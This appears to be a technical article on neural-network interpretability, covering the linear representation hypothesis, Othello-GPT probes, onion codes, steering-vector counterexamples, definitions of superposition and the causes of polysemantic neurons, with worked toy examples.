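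A small example shows why the linear probes had failed. If a number $r$ is +1 for discs belonging to the player about to move and −1 for the opponent's discs, a black disc gives +1 on black's turns and −1 on white's, and a white disc does the reverse. Over a whole game, both colours produce a mixture of +1 and −1, so a linear probe cannot use $r$ to tell them apart. Multiplying $r$ by a second number $t$, which is +1 on black's turns and −1 on white's, gives +1 for black discs and −1 for white ones, but multiplication is nonlinear. Nanda guessed that the original nonlinear probe had learned to do something equivalent to this multiplication.

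Separate linear probes for odd and even moves were nearly perfect. Nanda could change the network's predicted moves by reversing its activation along one of the probe's directions. He described this as the weakest part of the work, because it consisted of a few case studies and he had to tune the strength of each edit.

A paper with a systematic test followed in September 2023, about five months after the post. Wattenberg was a co-author. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, compared three probes on the same network:

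| Probe | Accuracy in its best layer |
|---|---|
| Linear, for black, white or empty | 75.0% |
| Nonlinear, for black, white or empty | 98.7% |
| Linear, for mine, yours or empty | 99.6% |

Researchers changed a disc's owner by adding one vector to the residual stream at each layer. This left an average of 0.10 errors, compared with 0.12 for the earlier method and 2.72 with no edit. They also erased discs, with an average of 0.02 errors. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) likewise found a linear representation of the board that affected the network's choice of move.

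The linear board representation does not explain everything the network does. In the second half of the game, the network often had the right legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where the probes could read the whole board. Nanda and Wattenberg's team suggested the network might be using simpler methods when few squares were empty.

### Who chooses the feature

The second paper is consistent with Li's measurements, since a linear probe still cannot recover whether a disc is black. The 2020 glossary defines a feature as any function of the input, which makes "black" a feature that the network represents nonlinearly. If a feature is instead a variable the network computes with, "mine" is a better candidate, because the network can use the same rules on both players' turns.

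Nanda and colleagues use gravity to illustrate the problem. Suppose a network calculates the gravitational force between two objects, and the activation of one neuron equals the square of the distance between them. The neuron represents distance nonlinearly, but it linearly represents squared distance, which is the quantity in Newton's law. They conclude that what counts as a natural feature "may be in the eye of the beholder".

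Defenders of the linear representation hypothesis can answer any counterexample by proposing a different feature, which could make the hypothesis impossible to refute. The Othello result is better evidence than a feature proposed only to answer a counterexample, because Olah made his prediction in advance and the new feature passed an intervention test that it could have failed. Anthropic's July 2024 note lists the "Li-Nanda exchange" among the evidence for linear representations. The correction is easy to miss because *Emergent World Representations* appeared at ICLR in 2023 with "nonlinear" still in its abstract, while the reply is on a personal website and in a workshop paper.

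### A neuron that means different things at different strengths

Anthropic's own researchers have also published counterexamples. In Anthropic's January 2024 notes, Brian Chen and Chris Olah described training one-layer language models to keep most neurons inactive, in the hope that each remaining neuron would have one meaning. But in one model, a single neuron responded to three unrelated kinds of phrase, and the model distinguished them by also using the residual stream.

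They then removed that option by replacing the residual stream with the MLP block's output. One neuron now fired weakly on personal pronouns and strongly on the "m" of "diplomacy", and no other neuron distinguished the two. The model predicted words such as "was" and "had" after weak activity and "acy" after strong activity. This is a real case of two features represented by different magnitudes in the same direction, as Monday and Tuesday are in the imaginary network.

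Chen and Olah explained how a model can read such a code. Let a neuron's value $x$ be 1 for feature A, 2 for B and 3 for C, and let the output layer give them the scores $x$, $3x-3$ and $5x-8$:

| $x$ | Score for A | Score for B | Score for C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | −3 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 6 | 7 |

The correct feature has the highest score in every row. Multiplying all the scores by 100 would make the model almost certain of its answer. But doubling the activation for A gives B, although it should give a stronger A under the scaling rule.

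The researchers wrote that this "directly opposes the linear representation hypothesis". But they had produced the code by forcing activity to be sparse and cutting the residual stream, which severely limited the model's performance, so they treated the result mainly as a warning about the training method.

### Onion codes

In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (2024), Csordás, Manning and colleagues found a similar code in networks without doing anything to encourage it. A recurrent network reads one token at a time and keeps its memory in a single vector. The researchers trained such networks to read up to nine random tokens, drawn from 30 symbols, and then repeat them. Even the smallest network, whose memory held 48 numbers, repeated 95% of the sequences perfectly.

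The researchers first expected each position in the sequence to have its own subspace of the memory. To test this, they searched for a rotation of the memory that would let them swap the token at one position without disturbing the others. When this failed in the smaller networks, they looked for subspaces that stored pairs of neighbouring tokens.

In the smallest networks, they noticed that the gates controlling how much of each new token enters the memory closed gradually as the sequence went on. This suggested that the networks stored the first token at a large scale, the second at a smaller scale, and so on. Suppose token $a$ is (1, 0), token $b$ is (0, 1), and the scales are 1, 0.1 and 0.01. The sequence $b, a, a$ becomes

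$$(0, 1) + 0.1\,(1, 0) + 0.01\,(1, 0) = (0.11,\ 1).$$

The largest component is $b$, so the network outputs $b$ and subtracts it. That leaves (0.11, 0), in which the $a$ at scale 0.1 is the largest component. The network removes one layer at a time, which is why the researchers call this an onion representation. No direction belongs to a single position. The 0.11, for example, combines an $a$ from the second position with an $a$ from the third.

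To test the idea, Csordás and colleagues changed a token by adding the difference between the new and old tokens' vectors, scaled for its position. The table shows how often each kind of edit produced the intended sequence:

| Size of memory | Subspace for each token | Subspace for each pair | Onion edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 0% | 1% | 83% |
| 64 | 0% | 1% | 87% |
| 128 | 1% | 54% | 89% |
| 256 | 18% | 97% | 91% |
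| 512 | 91% | 100% | 95% |
| 1,024 | 100% | 100% | 94% |

The onion edit also works in the largest networks, which do have a subspace for each position, so its success alone does not prove that a network uses an onion code. The evidence that the small networks use one also depends on linear searches having failed, and the Othello exchange showed that such a search can fail because researchers are looking for the wrong variable. Csordás and colleagues had some protection against this error because their linear method worked on equally small networks that did not receive their own outputs as input. In the onion networks, both linear and ordinary nonlinear probes failed, and only probes that removed each token before reading the next succeeded. The onion code is therefore harder for defenders of the linear hypothesis to explain than the Othello result.

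### Why the counterexamples may apply only to small models

The researchers described their result as a counterexample to the strong form of the hypothesis, which Lewis Smith set out in *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong*. Defenders can accept the counterexample and still doubt that it matters for language models. The linear solution became available as the networks grew. With 30 symbols and nine positions, a linear code needs 270 distinguishable directions, while an onion code needs only 30, which favors the onion code in a network with a 64-number memory. The onion code is also useful only for recalling things in order or in reverse order, whereas a language model has to look up facts in any order. A language model also has many features active at once, and slight interference could easily corrupt a code that depends on exact sizes.

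Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, reported that nobody had yet found a causal variable with a nonlinear representation in a pretrained large language model. They counted the multidimensional features that Engels and colleagues had found as linear. The report was a concession, because Geiger had also co-written the onion paper.

Csordás and colleagues had anticipated the objection about size. They argued that language models, though much bigger, may be under similar pressure to compress because they represent an enormous number of features in a relatively small residual stream, but they had not tested this in transformers. They also pointed out that most interpretability methods can find only linear structure, so the lack of other nonlinear examples is less informative.

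Researchers cannot solve that problem by allowing any nonlinear method. To show that a network implements an algorithm, they usually define a map from its activations to the algorithm's variables, then check that changing a variable has the predicted effect. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if the map can be arbitrarily complicated, then under reasonable assumptions any network can be matched to any algorithm, so a match would not be evidence that the network implements the algorithm. Critics therefore need a limit on complexity that is looser than linearity but still rules out most maps. The onion edit is a good example of a method within such a limit, because it uses one vector for each token and a simple formula for the scale at each position.

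### One steering vector for four tasks

In November 2026, John Hewitt of Columbia University tried to produce counterexamples in common language models. *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Hewitt, 2026) quotes Olah's two July 2024 rules word for word and tests each with one experiment. Both experiments use steering vectors that Hewitt trained by gradient descent to produce a chosen kind of response, with a penalty to limit other changes to the model's output.

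The first experiment tests intensity as scaling. Hewitt trained a single vector $\mathbf{v}$ and four strengths, $\alpha_1$ to $\alpha_4$. Adding $\alpha_i\mathbf{v}$ steers the model towards the $i$-th of four tasks and none of the others. One task is to write responses that another language model will judge negative in tone. If the direction stood for negativity, a longer vector should make the response more negative, but switching to another of the four strengths changes the task instead.

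The second experiment tests composition as addition, the rule that adding two steering vectors should produce a response with both of their properties. Hewitt trained two vectors, $\mathbf{v}_1$ and $\mathbf{v}_2$, that each steer the model well for one task. Their sum, $\mathbf{v}_1+\mathbf{v}_2$, instead steers it towards an unrelated third task.

Hewitt accepts that linear probes and additive steering often work well, and does not conclude that linear directions never exist. Hewitt argues that researchers should not rely on linearity when they are trying to control or monitor a model, and should test each intervention thoroughly. The experiments support this advice, because testing Hewitt's vector at only one strength would not have shown what it did at the other three.

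### Whether a trained vector is a feature

Defenders of the hypothesis can reply that Hewitt's vectors are not natural features. The hypothesis concerns the directions a model uses when it processes text, while gradient descent can search a huge number of vectors for one with a strange effect. Nanda had a similar worry about the edits in the first Othello paper, and wrote that with such a powerful method it is easy to "wildly diverge" from how the model originally worked.

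Hewitt anticipated this objection and rejects it. Researchers often make a steering vector by averaging the activations for texts with some property and subtracting the average for texts without it, or by taking a direction from a sparse autoencoder. Hewitt sees no reason to call either kind more natural than a trained vector, noting that averages in high-dimensional spaces are strange objects too. Hewitt also argues that trained vectors steer better and damage text quality less. In Hewitt's view, anyone who thinks naturalness matters should offer a defensible definition that excludes trained vectors, and such a definition may well exist.

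Researchers already use patching, which Geiger and colleagues call an interchange intervention, and which inserts only values that the network produces on real inputs. A defender of the linear representation hypothesis could say that only such values count as evidence about a model's features. The onion code meets this standard, because Csordás and colleagues showed that their edits are equivalent to interchange interventions. Hewitt's vectors may not meet it, because Hewitt trained them for their effect on the output, and nothing in the training requires them to resemble activations the model would produce by itself.

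The objection is reasonable, but this standard would also exclude much of the evidence *for* the hypothesis. When researchers add five times the bridge direction to a model's activations on a cake recipe, they too may be creating an activation that no real text produces. Defenders who set aside Hewitt's experiments for this reason would have to set aside many successful steering experiments too, and rely more on probes and patching.

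### Agreement on the wording

Critics and defenders now work from the same text, Olah's July 2024 note. Csordás and colleagues cite it, and Hewitt copies its two rules exactly. The wording of these rules is therefore close to settled, but researchers still disagree about what the word "feature" in them covers, as in the arguments over black discs and trained vectors.

The rules also leave unclear whether the onion code breaks them. If "$a$ is in first place" and "$a$ is in second place" are separate features, with the vectors (1, 0) and (0.1, 0), then the memory is the sum of its features' vectors, as the addition rule requires. The scaling rule seems to fail, because shrinking the first vector to a tenth of its length gives the second. But in a footnote to the passage Hewitt quotes, Olah allows that features that are only ever on or off might need a different scaling rule, and these features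 are of that kind. A defender could therefore argue that the best-documented counterexample obeys both rules.

The onion code clearly lacks a linear way to read each feature back out, which Olah left open as a requirement. Garg and colleagues note that a network can store $m$ features, of which $k$ are active at once, in a number of neurons proportional to $k\log(m/k)$ if it can use nonlinear decoding. A network with few neurons may therefore benefit from giving up linear reading. Whether the small recurrent networks refute the hypothesis depends on whether the hypothesis requires linear reading.

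The evidence for the weak form is strong, and the Othello network is one of the clearest cases. The strong form remains unproven for large language models. Hewitt's second experiment is potentially the most serious challenge to the strong form, because no footnote makes an exception to the addition rule. To make the challenge decisive, a critic would need to find two vectors that a language model produces on ordinary text and show that their sum means something unrelated to either.

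## How superposition was defined

A network that represents features as directions can keep them completely separate only if the directions are at right angles, and a layer with 512 dimensions has room for only 512 such directions. *Superposition* is the idea that networks represent more features than a layer has dimensions by letting the directions overlap slightly. The number of *nearly* perpendicular directions can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions. Researchers were using the word loosely by 2020. They had a mathematical model of superposition in 2022 and a formal definition in 2026, but the definition doesn't exactly match their earlier use of the word.

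### From a conjecture to an experiment

The idea of superposition has two sources. Arora and colleagues had suggested that the vector for a word with several senses might be a sum of vectors for the separate senses. Researchers who studied single neurons kept finding some that responded to unrelated things, and guessed that other neurons helped to tell those things apart. Elhage and colleagues give both sources in the current web version of *Toy Models of Superposition*, but in the copy they posted to arXiv a week after publication, they trace the idea only to the research on neurons. They later thanked two readers, Trenton Bricken and Manjari Narayan, for telling them about related work they had missed. The web page still has its original date, September 14, 2022, so readers have to compare it with the arXiv copy to see what changed.

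LessWrong users discussed some of the same ideas before the article appeared. One user had proposed rotating a network's parameters to find axes that people could interpret, and expected well-trained networks to have little superposition. Another user disagreed, arguing that if two features each appear independently in 5% of inputs, giving each its own neuron is wasteful because they rarely appear together. The user put the chance of both appearing at 0.025%. The correct figure is 0.25%, which is still small.

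The first user accepted the argument and asked for an example of a layer in superposition whose features were known. The other user didn't know of one but said a researcher could make one by training a tiny autoencoder on artificial data, varying the sparsity of the data and the width of the middle layer, and then inspecting the weights. A commenter replied that Anthropic already had a draft on small models of this kind, but that they were not free to share it.

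### A network that rebuilds its input

In the experiment Anthropic published, each input is a list of $n$ numbers, one per feature. A feature is zero with probability $S$, its *sparsity*, and otherwise has a random value between 0 and 1. The network squeezes the list $x$ into a shorter list of $m$ numbers, $h = Wx$, and then tries to rebuild the original:

$$x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{T}Wx + b).$$

Column $i$ of the matrix $W$, written $W_i$, is the direction for feature $i$. Multiplying by $W^T$ reads each feature back along its own direction, so the entries of $W^TW$ are the overlaps $W_i \cdot W_j$ between directions. The bias $b$ is a learned number for each feature. Training minimises

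$$L = \sum_x \sum_i I_i\,(x_i - x'_i)^2,$$

where the importance $I_i$ sets how much an error on feature $i$ costs.

In one set of runs, Elhage and colleagues had a network represent 20 features in five dimensions, with each feature 30% less important than the one before. Without the ReLU, the network always represented the five most important features at right angles to one another and dropped the other fifteen. With the ReLU, it did the same when every feature was always active. As the features became sparser, it began to represent more of them, at first by putting pairs of less important features in opposite directions. At high sparsity, all the features were in superposition. In the course notes *Geometry of Distributed Representations*, Bau (2024) calls it counterintuitive that sparser features become *more* entangled.

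A network can store two features in one dimension and make mistakes only when both are active. Suppose the features have directions 1 and −1. If only the first is active, at 0.8, then $h = 0.8$. The network computes 0.8 for the first feature and −0.8 for the second, and the ReLU changes the −0.8 to the correct value, 0. If the second is also active, at 0.5, then $h = 0.3$, and the network outputs 0.3 and 0 instead of 0.8 and 0.5.

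*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), calculates the error for two independent features that are either on or off. If each is on with probability $p$, keeping one feature and ignoring the other gives an average total squared error of $p$, while representing them in opposite directions gives $2p^2$. At the LessWrong user's 5%, these errors are 0.05 and 0.005. Using opposite directions gives the smaller error whenever $p$ is below one half.

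Elhage and colleagues made the same point about larger networks by splitting the loss in two. For a network without the ReLU, the loss behaves like

$$\sum_i I_i\,(1-\|W_i\|^2)^2 + \sum_{i\neq j} I_j\,(W_j\cdot W_i)^2.$$

The first sum falls as the network represents more features. The second is *interference*, the error that one feature causes in the reading of another. Because it squares each overlap, a negative overlap costs as much as a positive one, and it never pays to represent more features than there are dimensions. With the ReLU and a single active feature of value 1, the interference becomes

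$$\sum_{i\neq j} I_j\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W_j\cdot W_i + b_j)^2.$$

Negative overlaps now add nothing to the loss, and a negative bias can cancel small positive ones. As features become sparser, two of them are active together less often, so the case where only one is active accounts for more of the loss.

### Five features in two dimensions

In the best-known result, a network was given five features to represent in a plane. When the features were dense, it represented only the two most important, at right angles. At 80% sparsity it represented four, in two opposite pairs, and at 90% it represented all five, arranged as a pentagon.

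In a regular pentagon, neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart and the others 144 degrees apart. For directions of length one, the overlaps are therefore cos 72° = 0.31 and cos 144° = −0.81. The table follows one input, in which only feature 1 is active, with a value of 1:

| Step | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 | Feature 4 | Feature 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading along each direction | 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.81 | 0.31 |
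| After the ReLU, with no bias | 1 | 0.31 | 0 | 0 | 0.31 |
| After the ReLU, with a bias of −0.31 | 0.69 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The same with directions of length 1.20 and a bias of −0.45 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The ReLU removes the two negative readings and the bias removes the two positive ones, but the bias also shrinks the correct answer. Longer directions make up for this exactly only when the feature's value is 1. An input of 0.5, for example, would come out as 0.28. Elhage and colleagues found that trained networks use only a slight negative bias and somewhat longer directions. Their formula for the length, $1/(1-b)$, assumes that the network subtracts $b$, although their main equation adds it.

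The pentagon fails when certain pairs of features are active together. If features 1 and 3 both have the value 1, the settings in the last row give 0.45 for feature 2 and zero for every other feature, much as Tuesday plus Thursday gave Wednesday on the circle of days. At 90% sparsity, about 8% of inputs have two or more active features.

The arrangement also depends on the features being alike. When the researchers made one of five equally important features about 2.5 times rarer than the others, the best solution dropped it and put the remaining four in two opposite pairs.

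To measure how much room a feature gets, Elhage and colleagues defined its *dimensionality*. They rescale the feature's direction to length one, add up the squares of its overlaps with all the directions, including the feature's own, and divide the squared length of the original direction by that total. If every direction already has length one, this simplifies to

$$D_i = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_{j\neq i} (W_i\cdot W_j)^2}.$$

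A feature at right angles to all the others scores 1, and a feature that the network ignores scores 0. Each feature in the pentagon scores $1/(1 + 2\times0.31^2 + 2\times0.81^2)$, or 2/5, so the five scores add up to 2, the number of dimensions available. In larger networks, with 400 features and 30 dimensions, the scores clustered at particular fractions, such as 1/2 for opposite pairs, 2/3 for triangles and 3/4 for tetrahedra. This geometry seemed "too elegant to be true" to the researchers, who thought it might be partly specific to the toy model. They were more confident that superposition itself would occur in real networks.

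### What the published comments changed

The three outside comments in the arXiv copy, from Redwood Research, DeepMind and OpenAI, all report replications. Each group wrote its own code from a description in an early draft, so a bug in Anthropic's code is unlikely to explain the results. The web page has since gained seven more comments, one of them by two of the original authors.

Tom McGrath of DeepMind calculated the exact loss for two features in one dimension, leaving out the bias, and found that both features can point the same way, with weights of about 0.71. If both have the value 1, the network rebuilds them perfectly, but if only one does, it outputs 0.5 for each. McGrath called this the "confused feature" regime, which occurs when both features are important and often active. His calculation also showed that the best weights shift gradually with sparsity in one part of the article's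 diagram of when superposition occurs, which explains why that part looks blurry.

Kshitij Sachan of Redwood Research reported that the diagram looks quite different with activation functions other than the ReLU. Whether superposition occurs therefore depends on the network's design as well as on the data. Redwood's later paper measures each feature's share of the space and calls it *capacity*. Shi and colleagues show that this is the same quantity Anthropic calls dimensionality.

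Elhage and colleagues noticed that the features' dimensionalities seemed to add up to the number of dimensions when the features were packed efficiently, but didn't know why. Fred Zhang, a doctoral student at Berkeley, explained this using leverage scores, which measure how much each row contributes to a matrix. The scores always add up to the matrix's rank, and they roughly equal the dimensionalities when the directions are well spread out.

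Another comment challenged the article's prediction that removing superposition from a model would greatly harm its performance. Adam Jermyn, Evan Hubinger and Nicholas Schiefer trained toy networks with enough neurons to give each feature its own, and suggested that, at least in some limits, removing superposition may not harm performance. Anthropic's own researchers, Henighan, Carter and colleagues, noted in *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent* (2023) that the 2022 experiments covered only networks with unlimited training data.

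These comments corrected and extended the results, but none of them addressed what the "most principled definition" of superposition would be, which the article listed as an open problem.

### Storing features and computing with them

The pentagon network only has to reproduce its input. Real networks also compute new features from old ones, and Elhage and colleagues tested whether a network could do this in superposition. They trained a network with 40 neurons to output the absolute values of 100 features, which now ranged from −1 to 1. The obvious method uses two neurons for each feature, because $|x| = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$, so 40 neurons could handle only 20 features. The network used each neuron for one feature when the features were dense and for several when they were very sparse.

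One trick they found makes the interference lopsided. For example, a neuron can compute $\mathrm{ReLU}(2x_1 - \tfrac{1}{2}x_2)$, then add half of the result to the first output and twice the result to the second. If only $x_2$ is active, at −1, the second output gets the correct value, 1, and the first gets an error of 0.25. If only $x_1$ is active, at 1, the first output is correct but the second gets an error of 4. Another neuron then pushes the second output far below zero, and the final ReLU sets it to zero.

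Later theory suggests that a network must be much wider to compute features than to store them. Shi and colleagues describe a result by Adler and Shavit about features that are either on or off, with only a few on at once. Storing $d'$ such features requires a layer whose width grows like $\log d'$. Computing $d'$ new features, each of which is on when two particular inputs are both on, requires a fixed-depth network whose width grows at least like $\sqrt{d' \log d'}$. For a million features, ignoring constants, those widths are about 20 and 4,500.

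The second figure applies to a design that must be able to perform any task in a large family, so a network built for a single task may be narrower. Hänni and colleagues constructed one that computes every pairwise combination of its inputs. Each neuron connects to a random set of inputs and becomes active when at least two of them are on. Averaging the neurons connected to both inputs in a pair shows whether both are on. The result mainly concerns enormous networks. If each of a million inputs has its own neuron, the guaranteed width, again ignoring constants, is about 25 billion. Hänni and colleagues also showed that all these combinations can be read from suitable networks with random weights.

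### A disputed case of computation

In 2025, Braun and colleagues trained a network with 50 neurons to apply the ReLU function to 100 sparse features. It did better than a network that handled 50 features perfectly and ignored the rest. They took this as evidence that the trained network was computing more functions than it had neurons, and called the setup *compressed computation*.

Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2025), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, found another explanation. The network's residual stream mixed the inputs slightly, so the real training target was

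$$y = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) + Mx,$$

where $M$ is a matrix that nobody had meant to include. The network's advantage varied with the size of $M$ and vanished when the researchers removed it. The neurons' directions were also concentrated in the part of the space where $M$ was strongest. The network was apparently gaining from the accidental linear term. The "probably" in the title is fair, because a substitute that Bhagat and colleagues built from $M$ alone reproduced the general pattern of losses but didn't match the trained network.

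Stefan Heimersheim, that paper's senior author, had also worked on the original experiment and later returned to the question with Ferreira da Silva. Shi and colleagues recount that the two removed the residual stream and trained the network on the ReLU functions alone. When trained with squared error, the network handled only half of the 100 features. With the fourth power of the error, it handled all 100, using five to seven neurons for each feature and each neuron for ten to twelve features.

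A small calculation suggests why the power matters. An error of 1 on one of two features gives a loss of 1 whether errors are squared or raised to the fourth power. An error of 0.8 on both gives a loss of 1.28 when squared but 0.82 when raised to the fourth power, so only the fourth power favours sharing. When the researchers copied one feature's activity pattern onto another feature's neurons, the strongest output moved to the second feature in every pair they tested. This is much better evidence of computation in superposition than the original loss figures, although the network's answers were about a fifth too small.

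### Linear and nonlinear superposition

In all of the 2022 experiments with independent features, superposition needed a nonlinear step to clean up the interference. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, argue that this is only one kind. For a set of features to be in superposition under their definition:

1. Each feature's direction must overlap with the direction of at least one other feature in the set.
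2. A single decoder must recover every feature in the set to within a chosen tolerance $\varepsilon$.

A decoder $\psi$ is any rule for reading the features $f$ back from the layer. It recovers feature $i$ well enough if

$$R_i^2 = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[(f_i - \psi(Wf)_i)^2\big]}{\mathrm{Var}[f_i]} \geq 1-\varepsilon,$$

which means that the average squared error is at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the feature's own variance. If a linear decoder can do this, the feature is in *linear superposition*. If only a nonlinear one can, it is in *nonlinear superposition*.

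The pair of features with directions 1 and −1 is a nonlinear case. When each is independently on 5% of the time, a ReLU decoder scores about 0.95, while no linear decoder can score above 0.5, however rare the features are. McGrath's two features that point the same way are a linear case if they always have equal values. A linear decoder then recovers both perfectly from one dimension, because each helps to reconstruct the other.

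Prieto and colleagues found a milder version of this in text. They trained a ReLU autoencoder to reconstruct which of 10,000 common words appeared in passages from Wikipedia. The months formed a circle, with "Christmas" close to "December", so the presence of "December" helped the model reconstruct "Christmas". Such arrangements were more common when the middle layer was very narrow or when training penalised large weights.

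When a linear network compresses correlated data, it keeps the combinations of features that vary most, a method known as principal component analysis. Elhage and colleagues treated this method as an alternative to superposition and wrote that the two "trade off with one another". Prieto and colleagues regard it as a form of superposition, which broadens the concept. Researchers could therefore agree on every weight in a network and still disagree about whether its features are in superposition.

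### Which definition is standard

The September 2026 survey by Shi and colleagues bases its account of the theory on the definition by Prieto and colleagues. No other formal definition is closer to being standard. But the survey opens with the looser definition, that a network represents more features than it has dimensions, and the two definitions don't always agree.

The 2022 article had already described superposition in three ways. It "simply means that there are more features than dimensions". It occurs when the matrix $W^TW$ is not invertible, meaning that no linear step can undo it. And it is what happens when a feature's dimensionality lies between 0 and 1. Four small cases separate these descriptions from each other and from the 2026 definition:

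| Case | More features than dimensions | $W^TW$ not invertible | Dimensionality between 0 and 1 | 2026 definition, with $\varepsilon = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One dimension, opposite directions, each feature on 5% of the time | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The same, with each feature on half the time | Yes | Yes | Yes | No, because no decoder recovers them well |
| One dimension, with the second feature ignored | No, since it represents only one | Yes | No | No |
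| Two dimensions, with two features 60 degrees apart | No | No | Yes, 0.8 each | Yes, as part of a larger set of features |

The last row is the most awkward case for the new definition. Two dimensions are enough for two features, and a linear decoder can separate them exactly, but they still count as in superposition because their directions overlap. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that the definition can hold even when there are no more features than dimensions, so they add a second measure, the *packing degree*, which is the largest number of features that a given kind of decoder can recover, divided by the number of dimensions. Only a value above 1 shows that a layer holds more usable features than dimensions.

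The definition also doesn't specify the tolerance, $\varepsilon$. With the LessWrong user's 5%, the best possible decoder scores just under 0.95, so the two features are in superposition if $\varepsilon$ is 0.1 but not if it is 0.05. The definition doesn't specify what the features are, either. Two properties that always have equal values are in linear superposition if they count as two features, but not in superposition at all if they count as one.

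Researchers can't check either condition in a language model until they have decided what the features are and estimated their directions, for example with a sparse autoencoder. A mistake at either step could make features appear to be in superposition when they aren't, or hide real superposition.

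## Whether superposition explains neurons with several meanings

Researchers first proposed superposition to explain *polysemanticity*, the observation that many neurons respond to several unrelated things. A forum post called *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* criticizes researchers and grant-makers for often treating the two words as synonyms. A researcher can see polysemanticity by looking at one neuron, whereas superposition is a claim about how many features a whole layer holds, and is only one possible explanation for polysemanticity. The distinction became more important in October 2026, when one of the people who introduced superposition argued that it was the wrong explanation, and that there was much less to explain about most neurons than researchers had thought.

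### When two triggers are unrelated

Researchers observed neurons with several meanings before they used superposition to explain them. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) traces the observation in machine learning to a 2016 paper by Nguyen and colleagues on *multifaceted* neurons, which respond to many different kinds of input. Neuroscientists call a similar property of brain cells mixed selectivity. A polysemantic neuron is a multifaceted neuron that responds to unrelated kinds of input.

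In InceptionV1, one neuron responds to dogs' heads whether they face left or right, so it is multifaceted but not polysemantic. Another responds to both cats and cars, so it is polysemantic. Olah and colleagues considered whether it detected something cats and cars share, but the images they optimised to activate it showed whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts. They worried about polysemantic neurons because a single weight between two neurons with five meanings each stands for 25 possible connections.

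People can be wrong about whether two triggers are unrelated. A commenter on *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* imagined a researcher who knows little thermodynamics studying a direction that tracks entropy. The direction's activation rises when a system gets warmer and when two gases mix, so the researcher calls it polysemantic, not knowing that both changes raise entropy. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) points out that a neuron may also seem polysemantic because the inputs that activate it share a word with several senses. For example, a neuron that responds to "bank" in articles about rivers and about loans may only be detecting the word.

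### Two features in two neurons

Even truly unrelated triggers do not require superposition. Suppose a layer has two neurons and represents two features, "cat" and "car". The direction for "cat" is (0.71, 0.71) and the direction for "car" is (0.71, −0.71), so both are rotated by 45 degrees from the neurons:

| Input | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Reading along "cat" | Reading along "car" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
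| Cat | 0.71 | 0.71 | 1 | 0 |
| Car | 0.71 | −0.71 | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 1.41 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Suppose neuron 1 responds equally to cats and cars, and neuron 2's activation goes up for cats and down for cars. Both neurons are polysemantic, but this isn't superposition under any of the definitions in the previous section. There are only two features in two dimensions, their directions are at right angles, and each feature can be read correctly even when both are present. Rotating the axes 45 degrees would give each feature its own axis, which no rotation can do when a layer has more features than dimensions.

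The reason a network would arrange its features this way is less clear. An activation function acts on each neuron separately, which gives the network some reason to line its features up with its neurons. A ReLU neuron, for instance, could not output the −0.71 in the table. The forum post suggests that features might stay rotated anyway because training may stop at a solution that is good enough, correlated features may share a neuron, and some calculations need mixtures of features. Neurons that respond to $x+y$ and $x-y$, as in the second account of modular addition, look polysemantic to someone who varies $x$ and $y$ one at a time. The post's author also trained small networks that had plenty of neurons for a clean solution. These networks reached zero error but tended to use polysemantic neurons.

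The author thought that superposition caused a substantial share of polysemanticity, despite having no demonstration from a real model. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* provides suggestive evidence from AlexNet, an early image network. It compares the network's neurons with its principal components and finds the components more complete and easier to interpret. Principal components are at right angles and cannot outnumber the neurons, so the improvement comes from rotating the axes, not adding more. This doesn't rule out superposition in AlexNet, because a layer could have both superposition and poorly aligned axes.

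### Neurons that share by accident

In 2023, Lecomte and colleagues proposed another cause in a post, *Incidental polysemanticity*, and later in a workshop paper, *What Causes Polysemanticity?*. They used a toy network much like the one in *Toy Models of Superposition*, but gave it at least as many neurons as features, showed it one feature at a time, and added a penalty that encourages sparse activity.

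At the start of training, each feature has small random weights to every neuron. The penalty makes the largest of these weights grow and the others shrink, until one neuron represents the feature alone. With $m$ neurons, two features have a chance of $1/m$ of starting with the same favourite. If their weights to that neuron have the same sign, they interfere, and at least one of them loses its place. If the signs are opposite, which happens half the time, one feature makes the neuron positive and the other makes it negative. The final ReLU keeps them apart, so nothing pushes either feature off the neuron. With $n$ features there are about $n^2/2$ pairs, so the expected number of shared neurons is

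$$\frac{n^2}{2}\times\frac{1}{m}\times\frac{1}{2} = \frac{n^2}{4m}.$$

For 256 features, the formula predicts 64 shared neurons in a layer of 256 and 4 in a layer of 4,096. Experiments over that range of widths roughly matched these predictions. Adding neurons is therefore a poor way to prevent accidental sharing. A layer needs only as many neurons as features to make superposition unnecessary, but it needs close to the square of that number to avoid accidental sharing. The post suggests splitting a shared neuron into two slightly different copies and continuing to train, in the hope that each copy keeps one feature.

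A commenter expected the effect to shrink sharply, probably to nothing, if features sometimes appeared together. The respondent conceded that the result depended on features not appearing together, but defended this assumption as fairly realistic because most unrelated features rarely coincide. Lecomte and colleagues said their account was compatible with superposition. They left open how much of the polysemanticity in real networks is accidental, and whether anyone could tell from the trained network alone.

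Accidental sharing counts as superposition under some definitions but not others. It doesn't under the loose definition, because the layer has no more features than dimensions. But it meets both conditions of the 2026 definition by Prieto and colleagues, because the two features point in opposite directions and a ReLU can recover both. Shi and colleagues avoid the difficulty by separating the geometry from the cause, and say that labels on neurons establish "neither count nor geometry".

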